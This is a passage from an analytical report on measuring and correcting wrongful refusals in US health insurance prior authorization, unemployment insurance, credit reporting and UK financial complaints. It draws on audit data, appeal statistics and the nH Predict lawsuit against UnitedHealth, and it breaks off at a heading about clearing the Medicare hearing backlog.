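The clearest random audit of refusals in US health insurance is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It covers refusals from June 1 to 7, 2019, by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which together had nearly 80 percent of the program's members.

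The inspectors obtained a list of all 282,830 refusals the insurers had issued that week and drew 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals of payment. They removed 70 cases that were not real refusals of Medicare services, such as exact duplicate bills and requests for extras like gym memberships. That left 247 prior authorization cases and 183 payment cases.

Coding experts checked all 430 files against Medicare's coverage rules and, where relevant, the insurer's billing rules. In 162 cases, a physician also judged whether the patient needed the treatment. One physician could confirm that a refusal was right, but a panel of three had to agree before a treatment counted as medically necessary. This difference probably made the estimates somewhat low. However, the experts were not blinded, since they saw the insurers' reasons and knew that every case was a refusal.

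| | Prior authorization refusals | Payment refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Final sample | 247 | 183 |
| Met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95 percent interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Estimated number in the week | 1,631 | 28,949 |
| Met the rules and reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

The intervals are wide partly because the inspectors sampled relatively few cases from the insurers with the most refusals, to limit those insurers' paperwork. In the payment sample, 31 cases from one insurer represented about 66,600 refusals, or more than 2,000 each.

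These percentages are shares of refusals. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 5 percent of prior authorization requests and 9.5 percent of payment requests in 2018. At those rates, wrong refusals would be about 0.7 percent of all authorization requests and 1.7 percent of payment requests.

The last row of the table shows how much an institution misses if it waits for complaints. By the time the inspectors asked for the files, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong authorization refusals and a third of the wrong payment refusals. They may have reversed some of the others later, but by then a patient who needed a cancer scan could have waited three months or more.

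#### What went wrong

Two common causes of the wrong authorization refusals were insurers applying clinical criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain and asking for unnecessary documents. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Another said it lacked information about a patient's earlier use of a drug, although the records were already in the file.

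Staff mistakes or software faults caused most of the wrong payment refusals. In one case, an employee overlooked an authorization for a cancer patient's radiation treatment. In another, a claims system failed to recognize an authorization's dates. The sample was too small to estimate how common each cause was, so the study can't provide an error rate for software alone. Clinical staff reviewed the prior authorization requests before insurers refused them.

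An insurer that refused a request meeting Medicare's rules did not necessarily break them. CMS allowed insurers to add clinical criteria that did not contradict Medicare's, and its guidance was too vague for the inspectors to tell which of these refusals it would have accepted. Whether or not the refusal was allowed, a patient in fee-for-service Medicare would probably have received the treatment.

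Insurers blamed human error or programming in several cases, and some reversed refusals or repaired systems after inspectors asked about the cases. CMS agreed to recommendations that it clarify its guidance, update its audits and tell insurers to fix the sources of these mistakes. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists all three recommendations as implemented, the last in July 2025, but this does not show whether the error rate fell.

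#### No repeat so far

No later federal audit appears to have repeated the study. CMS's annual audits check a sample of refusals, but they did not produce an error rate, at least at the time of the inspectors' report.

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), one of two follow-up studies from that year, reports how often companies refused requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 and how often they reversed those refusals on appeal. The data came from 19 companies with about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). Patients and providers appealed only 18 percent of the refusals, and the error rate among the other 82 percent remains unknown.

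The companion study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, recommends that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and any contractor involved. CMS has not yet done so. If it did, it could draw a random sample of refusals every year without first asking each insurer for a list.

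### Unemployment insurance

US unemployment insurance has had such a routine for years. Under the Benefit Accuracy Measurement program, each state draws random samples of paid and denied claims every week. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the annual minimum at 480 paid claims, or 360 in the ten smallest states, plus 150 denials of each of three kinds. State investigators who are independent of the original decision then audit the cases.

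They do more than reread the file. As O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, explains, they conduct new interviews and collect new facts, though they examine only the ground on which the state refused the claim. O'Rourke's national results for refusals are for 2023:

| Ground for refusal | Cases | Wrong refusals | Share of these the state had already resolved | Share of these that normal procedure could not detect |
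|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 7,469 | 11.26% | 13.10% | 44.67% |
| The way the job ended | 7,719 | 11.05% | 2.20% | 20.74% |
| Conditions while unemployed, such as job searches | 7,726 | 12.94% | 10.45% | 37.57% |

These rates cover refusals in general, not only those by software. The last column shows the risk of auditing refusals from the file alone. If an employer underreported a worker's wages, the file can be consistent and still be wrong, so someone has to ask the worker.

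The federal scorecard *Department of Labor* puts the improper payment rate for paid claims at 12.40 percent in fiscal 2026, down from 13.14 percent the year before. That rate measures dollars, while the refusal rates count decisions, so similar rates do not mean that the two kinds of error cost the same. The program does not estimate the money lost through wrong refusals. A 1998 pilot study suggested that these losses could exceed 3 percent of benefits paid. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* gives outlays of $36 billion for 2025, so 3 percent would be more than $1 billion.

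According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information*, the official improper payment rate comes only from the sample of payments. A state under pressure to get below the 10 percent limit could therefore lower its rate by refusing more doubtful claims, even if many of those refusals were wrong. The sample of denied claims would show those errors, but no comparable limit applies to that sample.

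State results need caution because samples can be small and the error rate depends on what counts as an error. In the Labor Department's specimen report, the error rate among 128 refusals is 11.55 percent, plus or minus nearly six percentage points. California's auditors found something wrong with 97 percent of refusals based on past earnings, but only about 26 percent were wrong refusals. Most of the rest were correct refusals that the state had reached by a faulty procedure.

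Finding the error does not always get the worker paid. A worker who stopped filing weekly claims after the refusal usually can't collect for the weeks she missed. In Georgia, the state could not pay more than a quarter of the wrongly refused claims O'Rourke examined, probably because its decisions had become final. An institution that audits refusals should first make sure it can reopen them.

### When software decides which cases people see

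When software approves the easy requests and people decide the rest, an audit has to cover both streams. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests | What the audit should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Software approved | 8,000 | Wrong approvals, and cases a person should have seen |
| A person approved | 1,300 | Wrong approvals, and cases the software could have approved |
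| A person refused | 500 | Wrong refusals |
| The applicant withdrew | 200 | People who gave up over delays or demands for documents |

A simple random sample of 600 would include only about 30 refusals, so the insurer should sample each row separately and weight the results. It should also include withdrawals, which the unemployment program leaves out, because an applicant who gives up never appears among the refusals.

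The insurer should also report separate accuracy rates for paid and refused claims. New Hampshire Medicaid Quality's *Claims Quality Assurance* defines a measure that samples both paid and denied claims, which is better than checking payments alone, but it combines the two into one accuracy rate for each type of claim. An insurer that paid 90 percent of claims and was right about 99 percent of those could be wrong about one refusal in five and still report 97 percent accuracy.

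The routing can also fail. In one case from the 2022 study, an insurer's staff were supposed to choose the right taxpayer number whenever a provider had several, but the software did not send them those claims. It picked a wrong number, treated a physical therapist's practice as outside the insurer's network and refused a $108 bill. The insurer noticed only after the inspectors asked about that claim, and then found that the same error might have affected 163 others. This was a *shared fault*, a single defect that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. To look for such faults, auditors can take cases from every stream and use the written rules to decide where each should have gone, without seeing where the software sent it.

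Stacie Sutter, the billing executive who objected that software chooses which requests insurers might refuse, also told TechTarget that insurers should publish separate approval, refusal and overturn rates for requests they send to people and for those they don't. These rates would be useful, but a higher refusal rate among requests sent to people would not prove the routing unfair, because those requests are supposed to be harder.

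A small experiment can separate the two. The insurer takes 400 requests close to the routing threshold, lets the software approve a random half and sends the rest to reviewers without telling them about the test. Auditors later decide all 400 afresh. Suppose they find 16 wrong approvals in the software's half, and four wrong approvals and 18 wrong refusals in the reviewers' half. Human review then prevented 12 wrong approvals and caused 18 wrong refusals. Unless the wrong approvals are much more expensive than the wrong refusals, the insurer should let the software approve more of these requests.

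## What appeals catch and what they miss

The person who was refused starts the appeal, so it does not depend on the institution choosing to check its own refusals. She may also know something that is missing from the file, such as that the unpaid debt on her credit report belongs to her brother. Appeals can therefore catch wrong refusals that an auditor with only the file would pass as correct, but only if somebody contests them.

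### Six steps from refusal to repair

An appeal can correct a mistaken refusal only if the institution tells the person about the refusal and she understands the reason and files in time. A reviewer then has to look at the case afresh and have the authority to reverse the decision. The institution also has to fix whatever caused the error, or the system will make it again.

Some appeals fail because the notice of refusal is faulty. In HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply with Federal and State Requirements*, auditors estimated that 5,677 refusals of prior authorization in 2023, or 21 percent of those the audit covered, broke at least one requirement. The most common fault in the sample was a notice that left out contact information or was not in the patient's language, followed by a late notice. Some faults, such as not consulting the provider before refusing, would not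 have blocked an appeal.

A clear notice may still not give a person the information needed to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a borrower who is told she was refused for "insufficient credit history". She understands the reason, but she can't check the data behind it or see how the lender treated similar applicants. Stewart proposes letting her resubmit the application with changed details to see whether the answer changes, which would not require the lender to reveal its model.

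Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, this doesn't prove that people succeeded because of the evidence, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. Lawsuits are also a small and unusual selection of disputes.

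Many people never appeal because they don't know they can, according to the Los Angeles Times. Others are too ill or decide the amount isn't worth the trouble.

If the person does appeal, the reviewer may start from the first decision and repeat it. At Cigna, a second doctor upheld the refusal to cover a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer later overturned that refusal. Automation bias is as much a danger in appeals as in prior review, so reviewers should see the evidence before the software's conclusion. They also need authority to depart from the institution's criteria. If an insurer's internal rule is stricter than Medicare's, a reviewer who must apply that rule will uphold every refusal it wrongly causes.

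After a successful appeal, an institution can easily neglect to fix what caused the wrong decision, because the person who appealed is already satisfied. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the board chair of a nursing home association, who had to help residents of his own chain appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and they won every time. He has a financial interest, since insurers pay his company for those stays, but if his account is right, 11 successful appeals did not prevent a twelfth refusal.

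A designer can estimate what appeals contribute to *d*, the share of errors that later checks find, by multiplying the chances of success at each step. Suppose 90 percent of wrongly refused people receive a usable notice, 70 percent of those understand it, 25 percent of those file, and reviewers reverse 80 percent of the wrong refusals they see. The share of wrong refusals that appeals correct is then

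0.9 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 12.6 percent

Perfect reviewers would raise this to only about 16 percent, while doubling the number of people who file would raise it to 25 percent. With these invented numbers, simplifying the institution's forms would help more than training its reviewers.

Appeals are more likely than random audits to turn up a rare fault that affects several people. Suppose a software update wrongly refuses 20 people among a million refusals. A random audit of 1,000 refusals has about a 2 percent chance of including any of them. If each of the 20 has a 10 percent chance of appealing, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. But the reviewer will probably treat that refusal as an isolated mistake unless she asks why the software made it and searches for others like it.

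### What 10,000 refusals can reveal

The most complete figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million requests that insurers refused in full or in part that year. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7 percent of those, at least in part. For every 10,000 refusals, this gives:

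| What happened | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 928 |
| Appealed and upheld | 222 |
| Never appealed | 8,850 |

This estimate assumes for now that every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right. The share of all refusals that were wrong could then lie anywhere from 9.3 percent (the 928 reversed), if the 8,850 refusals that nobody appealed were all right, to 97.8 percent (928 + 8,850), if they were all wrong.

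In general, if *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *v* is the overturn rate, the share of wrong refusals lies between

av and av + (1 − a)

The width of this range is 1 − a, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. The institution can narrow it only by getting more people to appeal or by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed refusals, as federal inspectors did for one week of 2019. More detail about the appealed cases would not narrow it.

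The overturn rate of 80.7 percent falls inside the range, but it is a good estimate of the share of refusals that were wrong only if the refusals people appeal are typical of all refusals.

### Who appeals

Appealed refusals are probably not representative of all refusals. A doctor's office with time for one appeal will probably pick the case it expects to win, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate for all refusals. But the patient with the strongest case may be too sick to file. People may also be more likely to appeal when a lot of money is at stake, whether or not the refusal was wrong.

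KFF's figures for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in 2022 show how misleading an overturn rate can be. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

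Medical equipment has by far the highest overturn rate, but appeals reversed a smaller share of its refusals than of any other category's. Suppliers may have appealed only their best cases, or many of the refusals they did not appeal may have been just as wrong, and the table is consistent with either explanation.

Differences between insurers are equally hard to interpret. In 2024, people appealed only 1.6 percent of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage refusals and won 51.0 percent of those appeals, the lowest success rate of any insurer KFF compared. Appeals therefore reversed about 0.8 percent of Kaiser's refusals and did not test the 98.4 percent that no one appealed. A regulator who ranked insurers by overturn rate would put Kaiser first based on a small share of its refusals.

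### When a reversal does not mean an error

The calculation also counted every reversal as a corrected mistake. But the doctor may have left a scan out of the first request and sent it with the appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right both times on the evidence it had. The refusal was still wrong from the patient's side, because she was entitled to the treatment all along.

The chief revenue officer of Duly Health and Care, a large medical practice in Illinois, told the Los Angeles Times that about 60 percent of the practice's reversed refusals had followed an administrative error, such as missing records or confusion about what the insurer required. If the same were true nationally, and insurers were right to refuse in every such case, only 371 of the 928 reversals would correct an insurer's error, and the lower limit for wrong refusals would fall from 9.3 to 3.7 percent.

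It probably shouldn't fall that far, because the insurer sometimes causes the confusion. In the 2019 sample, inspectors found insurers asking for unnecessary documents and for records they already had.

Patients and providers appealed 7.5 percent of refusals in 2019 and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6 percent of all refusals. In the inspectors' sample, only 2.8 percent of refusals were both wrong based on the original file and reversed within three months. This suggests that perhaps half of the reversals depended on documents that weren't in the original file, though the comparison is rough because some reversals came later and the sample was small.

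Some of the 222 upheld refusals may also have been wrong, because reviewers could have made the same mistakes as the software.

Insurers could settle much of this by recording why they reversed each refusal. In an article by Connole, Miranda Yaver, who studies health policy at the University of Pittsburgh, recommends requiring them to do so. She would separate refusals that were inappropriate at the outset from those that involved a billing code error or a change in the patient's condition. The reasons for reversals are more useful than the overturn rate to an institution that wants to fix its software.

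### The 2025 figures and automatic independent review

In 2026, insurers had to publish results for the previous year under a new federal rule, which also covers Medicaid managed care, where private insurers run the coverage, and the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) averages the figures from the largest insurers:

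| Market | Standard requests refused | Overturn rate on appeal | Automatic independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% | No |

The 2024 Medicare Advantage overturn rate of 80.7 percent isn't directly comparable with the lower, later figure, which covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, weighted by their membership.

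Insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate a range for these markets like the one for 2024. An insurer that reports a rate of zero may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The last column may explain some of the difference between markets. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In the other two markets, the patient has to ask for an outside review. KFF notes that federal inspectors have suggested automatic referral encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal.

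An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a treatment costs $1,500, an independent reviewer would approve it 75 percent of the time, and preparing the file for that reviewer costs the insurer $400. If every refused patient goes to the reviewer, upholding the refusal saves the insurer an average of $375 on the treatment but costs it $400 for the file, so it does better to pay for the treatment. If only one patient in ten goes to the reviewer, upholding the refusal saves the insurer about $1,350 on average.

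An insurer can therefore have a higher overturn rate because its appeals work better, even if its first decisions are no worse. Automatic referral can't be the whole explanation, though. UnitedHealth reversed 81 percent of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which has no such referral, while the other insurers KFF examined there reversed between 22 and 48 percent.

None of the published figures separate refusals that software made or shaped from those that people made alone. Even the data on individual requests that HHS OIG wants CMS to collect would not show what part software played, and neither would the figures by plan and service that CMS is now testing. So nobody can yet use overturn rates to tell whether software refuses care more or less accurately than people do.

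### Refused nursing facility stays

Appeals succeed most often when insurers refuse admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients often go for nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In June 2024, insurers refused 12 percent of requests for admission, according to the June 2026 study by the HHS Office of Inspector General. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed refusals.

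Of 10,000 such refusals, people appealed 1,800 and insurers reversed 1,710. Under the same assumptions as before, between 17.1 and 99.1 percent of the refusals were wrong. That lower limit is nearly twice the figure for all Medicare Advantage refusals, which is a good reason to audit this service first. The inspectors concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and that the high reversal rate raised concerns about the refusals nobody appealed.

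naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all the requests. It refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that decided requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth refusals that people appealed. But if people appealed naviHealth's refusals about as often as others, the overturn rate for everyone else must have been around 92 percent. The problem was not confined to one contractor or its software.

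Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed refusals. At that rate, the first decision determines the outcome almost only for patients who don't appeal, and they may be the ones least able to fill in a form.

Insurers and their contractors refused 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent of requests from everyone else. The inspectors asked CMS to find out why, and CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

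Other types of care had much lower overturn rates. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers refused 65 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs. The HHS Office of Inspector General's companion study reports that insurers reversed 36 percent of those refusals on appeal. The refusal rate was more than five times the rate for nursing facilities, so even a modest error rate could affect many of the people who applied. Overturn rates alone don't show this, and they make the decisions on long-term care hospitals look much better than those on nursing facilities.

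### nH Predict and the "90 percent error rate"

The most widely repeated figure about automated refusals is the 90 percent error rate alleged for nH Predict, naviHealth's software for estimating how long a patient will need care. The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the software in place of doctors despite knowing about this error rate.

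The figure is an alleged overturn rate that the plaintiffs called an error rate. It rests on a later paragraph, where they claim that over 90 percent of refusals "are reversed" on appeal. They give no source and make the claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack first-hand knowledge. Nobody had tested the software's predictions on a random sample of patients.

They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Their footnote cites a KFF study of marketplace insurance in 2021, not of Medicare Advantage, where the share in 2024 was 11.5 percent. Even so, HEALTH CARE un-covered repeated the 0.2 percent figure in an October 2026 account of nH Predict.

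Together, the two allegations prove much less than either seems to. If people appealed 0.2 percent of 10,000 refusals and won 90 percent of those appeals, insurers would have reversed 18 refusals. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.2 to 99.98 percent. The inspectors' 97 percent for naviHealth is much better evidence because it comes from insurers' records, but it is also an overturn rate, and it covers all of naviHealth's refusals of admission, regardless of nH Predict's role in them.

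#### What UnitedHealth says

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that it did not use nH Predict to decide coverage and that the suit had no merit. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who review each patient's records and make any decision to refuse care. The company describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps staff and families plan.

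If this is correct, a physician reviews every refusal before it takes effect, but that does not show how many errors the physicians stop. They may also not be fully independent of the software, given the reported target of keeping stays within 1 percent of its prediction.

In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the claims about error and overturn rates. It also denied that more than 80 percent of the company's prior authorization refusals are reversed on appeal. This denial need not conflict with the 99.7 percent figure for nursing facilities, which covers one service in one month.

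#### Refusals after a successful appeal

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth issued new refusals as soon as patients won their appeals. Glennette Kell, who had badly injured her leg, entered a nursing facility in August 2023. UnitedHealth ended her coverage after about two weeks. An independent review organization restored it on September 27, but the company had already sent her a second refusal. She lost the next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself.

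The plaintiffs argue that reviewers can restore one patient's benefits on appeal but cannot make UnitedHealth change how it uses the software. They also allege that the company pays the few claims that reach a judge to prevent a ruling on the system. UnitedHealth accepts that independent reviewers can restore benefits in individual cases but denies the other allegations.

#### Where the case stands

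In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving anything about the software's accuracy.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The *Order* (2026) excludes the source code and underlying data, and does not settle whether the software decides coverage. It also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase is a reason to investigate, but it could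 include both more wrong refusals and fewer wrong approvals.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

### Disputes over credit reports

Lenders' software depends on credit reports, so one false entry can lead several lenders to refuse the same person. In the United States, that person can dispute the entry with the credit bureau that compiled the report. This is an appeal against the data rather than the refusal, and a lender that has already refused the application does not have to reconsider it when the bureau corrects its records.

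A credit bureau usually turns a dispute into a short electronic message and sends it to the lender or debt collector that supplied the entry. That company compares the message with its own records and replies. This works well when the bureau has confused two people, but poorly when the supplier's records contain the mistake, because the supplier then confirms the false entry against those same records.

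In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, researchers reviewed 1,001 people's credit reports with them and helped them dispute possible errors. About a quarter found an error that could affect their credit, and about a fifth of all participants obtained a change. Roughly four in five people who filed a dispute therefore got at least part of what they asked for.

That resembles the overturn rate in Medicare Advantage, but it is a much better indication of how common errors are. The researchers did not wait for people to complain, so the figures include participants who would never have checked their reports. Some changes may not have corrected an error, because a bureau has to delete an entry it can't verify, even if the entry is accurate.

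In a follow-up published in 2015, the commission returned to 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed at least some of the disputed information was wrong, while 37 now accepted it. The bureaus had failed to convince most of them, though either group could have been mistaken.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Experian, one of the three national credit bureaus, in January 2025. It alleged that Experian failed to pass on all the relevant information from consumers, that it accepted suppliers' answers even when they were improbable, and that false entries sometimes returned after Experian had deleted them. Experian rejected the allegations. If they are accurate, nobody independently reviewed the disputed information, and some corrections did not last.

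### Complaints to the UK Financial Ombudsman

In the United Kingdom, a customer who has complained to a bank or insurer without success can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service is free for individuals, and its decisions bind the company if the customer accepts them. In the year to March 2024 it upheld 37 percent of the complaints it resolved.

The ombudsman's uphold rate isn't directly comparable to the 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, where the insurer reviews its own decision. The ombudsman mostly sees complaints that the company has already considered and rejected. A company that corrects its obvious mistakes early leaves the ombudsman with harder cases than one that rejects every complaint, so it may have a lower uphold rate.

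The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, which can go beyond whether the company followed its rules. It may uphold a complaint about poor service even when the company's decision was correct. The rate of upheld complaints covers many products and does not separate automated decisions from others, so it can't be used as an error rate for lending or claims software.

### Appeals written with AI

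A language model can explain a refusal and draft an appeal letter in minutes, which could help people understand why they were refused and file an appeal. The Los Angeles Times describes Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer repeatedly refused to pay for a liver transplant. She won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeals, and received the transplant in May 2026. Her case shows that an appeal written with AI's help can succeed, but not whether a letter from her doctor with the same evidence would have worked as well.

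National figures show no surge in appeals up to 2024. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023, then slipped to 11.5 percent in 2024. The 2025 figures don't show whether the share has risen since, because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals.

If AI leads to many more appeals, the overturn rate could fall even as the system corrects more errors. Suppose people appealed 3,000 of every 10,000 refusals instead of 1,150, and won 40 percent of the additional appeals. Insurers would reverse 1,668 refusals instead of 928, although the overturn rate would drop from 80.7 to 55.6 percent. The possible range for the share of wrong refusals would also narrow, to between 16.7 and 86.7 percent.

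At two hours a case, reviewers would also need 6,000 hours instead of 2,300, and an insurer that didn't hire more of them would have to give each appeal less attention or let people wait. Software could sort the letters, but if it also rejects them, a person may never take a fresh look at the patient's case. A model can also invent a medical study or leave out an unfavorable fact, so reviewers have to check the evidence even when the letter is well written.

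The UK ombudsman already faces a similar problem with firms that file complaints on behalf of large numbers of customers. Since April 2025 it has charged these firms £250 for each case after the first ten in a year, reduced to £75 if the customer wins. Individuals still pay nothing. An insurer or lender could charge companies that file automated appeals in bulk in the same way, although too high a fee would also stop those companies from taking on sound but difficult cases.

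## How long it takes to correct an error

A late correction usually repairs less of the harm from a wrong refusal than a prompt correction does. A bank that takes two months to return a stolen $400 can still return all of it, but a stroke patient who wins a place in a rehabilitation unit after two months at home may have missed the weeks when therapy would have helped most. In the cost rule, this kind of delay lowers *r*, the share of the loss that a correction undoes.

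The time it takes to correct an error has three parts. *Detection* lasts until someone notices that the original decision may be wrong. *Decision* lasts from then until a reviewer confirms the error, including any time in a queue. *Repair* lasts from then until the person has the money, treatment or loan.

A hospital patient whose insurer refuses to cover a nursing facility learns of the refusal at once, so most of the delay comes from deciding whether to reverse it. A false entry in a credit report can go unnoticed for years until a lender refuses a loan because of it, so detection usually takes longest. Wrong approvals can also go undetected for years, as with the 2018 Medicare Advantage payments that CMS is still auditing. When the same fault affects thousands of people, detection is often slow, and repair can be too, because the institution has to find people who never complained.

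### Deadlines and actual times

Federal rules generally give a Medicare Advantage insurer 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal over treatment, 30 days for a standard one and 60 days for an appeal over a bill. Most employers' health plans have similar limits.

Hospital patients get an answer well within 30 days. However, the HHS inspector general found that they usually stay in the hospital while an insurer decides an appeal over their next stage of care, often for five to six days, HealthDay (2026) reports. For nursing facilities, where nearly all appeals succeed, the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports an average wait of about six days, with 17 percent of patients waiting ten days or more.

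Six days is twice the limit for an urgent appeal. Insurers may still have followed the rules, since some of these appeals may have been filed as standard ones and insurers can sometimes extend the deadline. But the wait can harm a patient even when the insurer is on time. Extra days in a hospital raise the risk of infections and falls, and KFF notes that many Medicare Advantage members owe a daily charge for hospital stays. At a hypothetical $300 a day, six days would cost $1,800, although a plan that charges only for the first few days of a stay might charge nothing more.

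Outside review takes longer. For most private plans, the reviewer has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and usually starts only after the insurer has rejected the patient's appeal. In the Cigna blood test case, the outside reviewer decided seven months after the test.

A US credit bureau has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry, plus up to 15 more if the person sends further information during that time. A bureau can meet this deadline without correcting anything if it accepts the answer of the company that supplied the entry without checking it. Even if the bureau corrects the entry, interest rates may have risen by the time the borrower applies again.

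US rules set a deadline for each step in correcting an unauthorized bank transfer, such as a withdrawal with a stolen card. The customer should report the transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the money to the customer. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days in some cases, including most card purchases. Once the bank confirms an error, it has one business day to correct it. The rules generally don't help someone whom a fraudster persuaded to send money, because the customer authorized that transfer.

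A short deadline can also encourage quick refusals. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Bank of America had used a simple automated fraud filter, instead of reasonable investigations, to reject claims from people who received unemployment benefits on prepaid cards. The bank answered many of these claims quickly and wrongly. An institution that reports how fast it decides disputes should therefore also audit a random sample of its rejections.

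### Medicare's five levels

Fee-for-service Medicare has the longest series of deadlines. A primer from HHS gives these limits:

| Level | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment contractor | 120 days | 60 days |
| 2 | Independent contractor | 180 days | 60 days |
| 3 | Administrative law judge | 60 days | 90 days |
| 4 | Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | 90 days |
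| 5 | Federal district court | 60 days | No limit |

The first four levels of appeal can take 300 days to decide a case without missing a deadline. If the clinic or patient also uses all the time allowed for filing, it takes 720 days, almost two years, before the case can go to court.

Small claims can't reach the later stages of appeal. In 2027, a case needs at least $200 in dispute to go before a judge, according to the payment contractor Noridian's *Administrative Law Judge (ALJ)*, and the minimum for court is several times higher.

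### The hearing backlog

The 90-day limit for a judge's decision lost almost all practical effect in the 2010s. The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, the part of HHS that employs the judges, took an average of 95 days per case in fiscal 2009. The table combines HHS figures on workload with the department's record of processing times.

| Fiscal year | New appeals | Annual capacity | Average processing time |
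|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 117,068 | 65,000 | 135 days |
| 2013 | 384,151 | 65,000 | 221 days |
| 2014 | 474,063 | 72,000 | 415 days |
| 2015 | 240,360 | 75,000 | 662 days |

Over these four years the office received about 866,000 more appeals than it closed. By the end of fiscal 2015 it had 884,017 pending, and HHS estimated that clearing them would take 11 years even if no more arrived. That count included 215,863 appeals that hospitals had already settled but the office had not yet removed from its system. Without them, the judges still had about 668,000 appeals, or nearly nine years of work.

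The office fell so far behind that it took 20 to 24 weeks just to enter a new appeal in the system, PBS reported. The average processing time had by then reached 572 days.

Hospitals blamed the backlog on recovery audits, which they considered out of control and which accounted for about half of the pending appeals. HHS pointed out that its other work had also more than quadrupled since 2010, while its funding had barely grown. It also blamed the lack of a filing fee, because five of the more than 20,000 parties that appealed in fiscal 2015 had filed over 40 percent of the cases. But the backlog would have grown even without those five, because the other parties filed well over 75,000 appeals that year. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the American Hospital Association had sued HHS over the delays in 2014.

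#### How HHS cleared it

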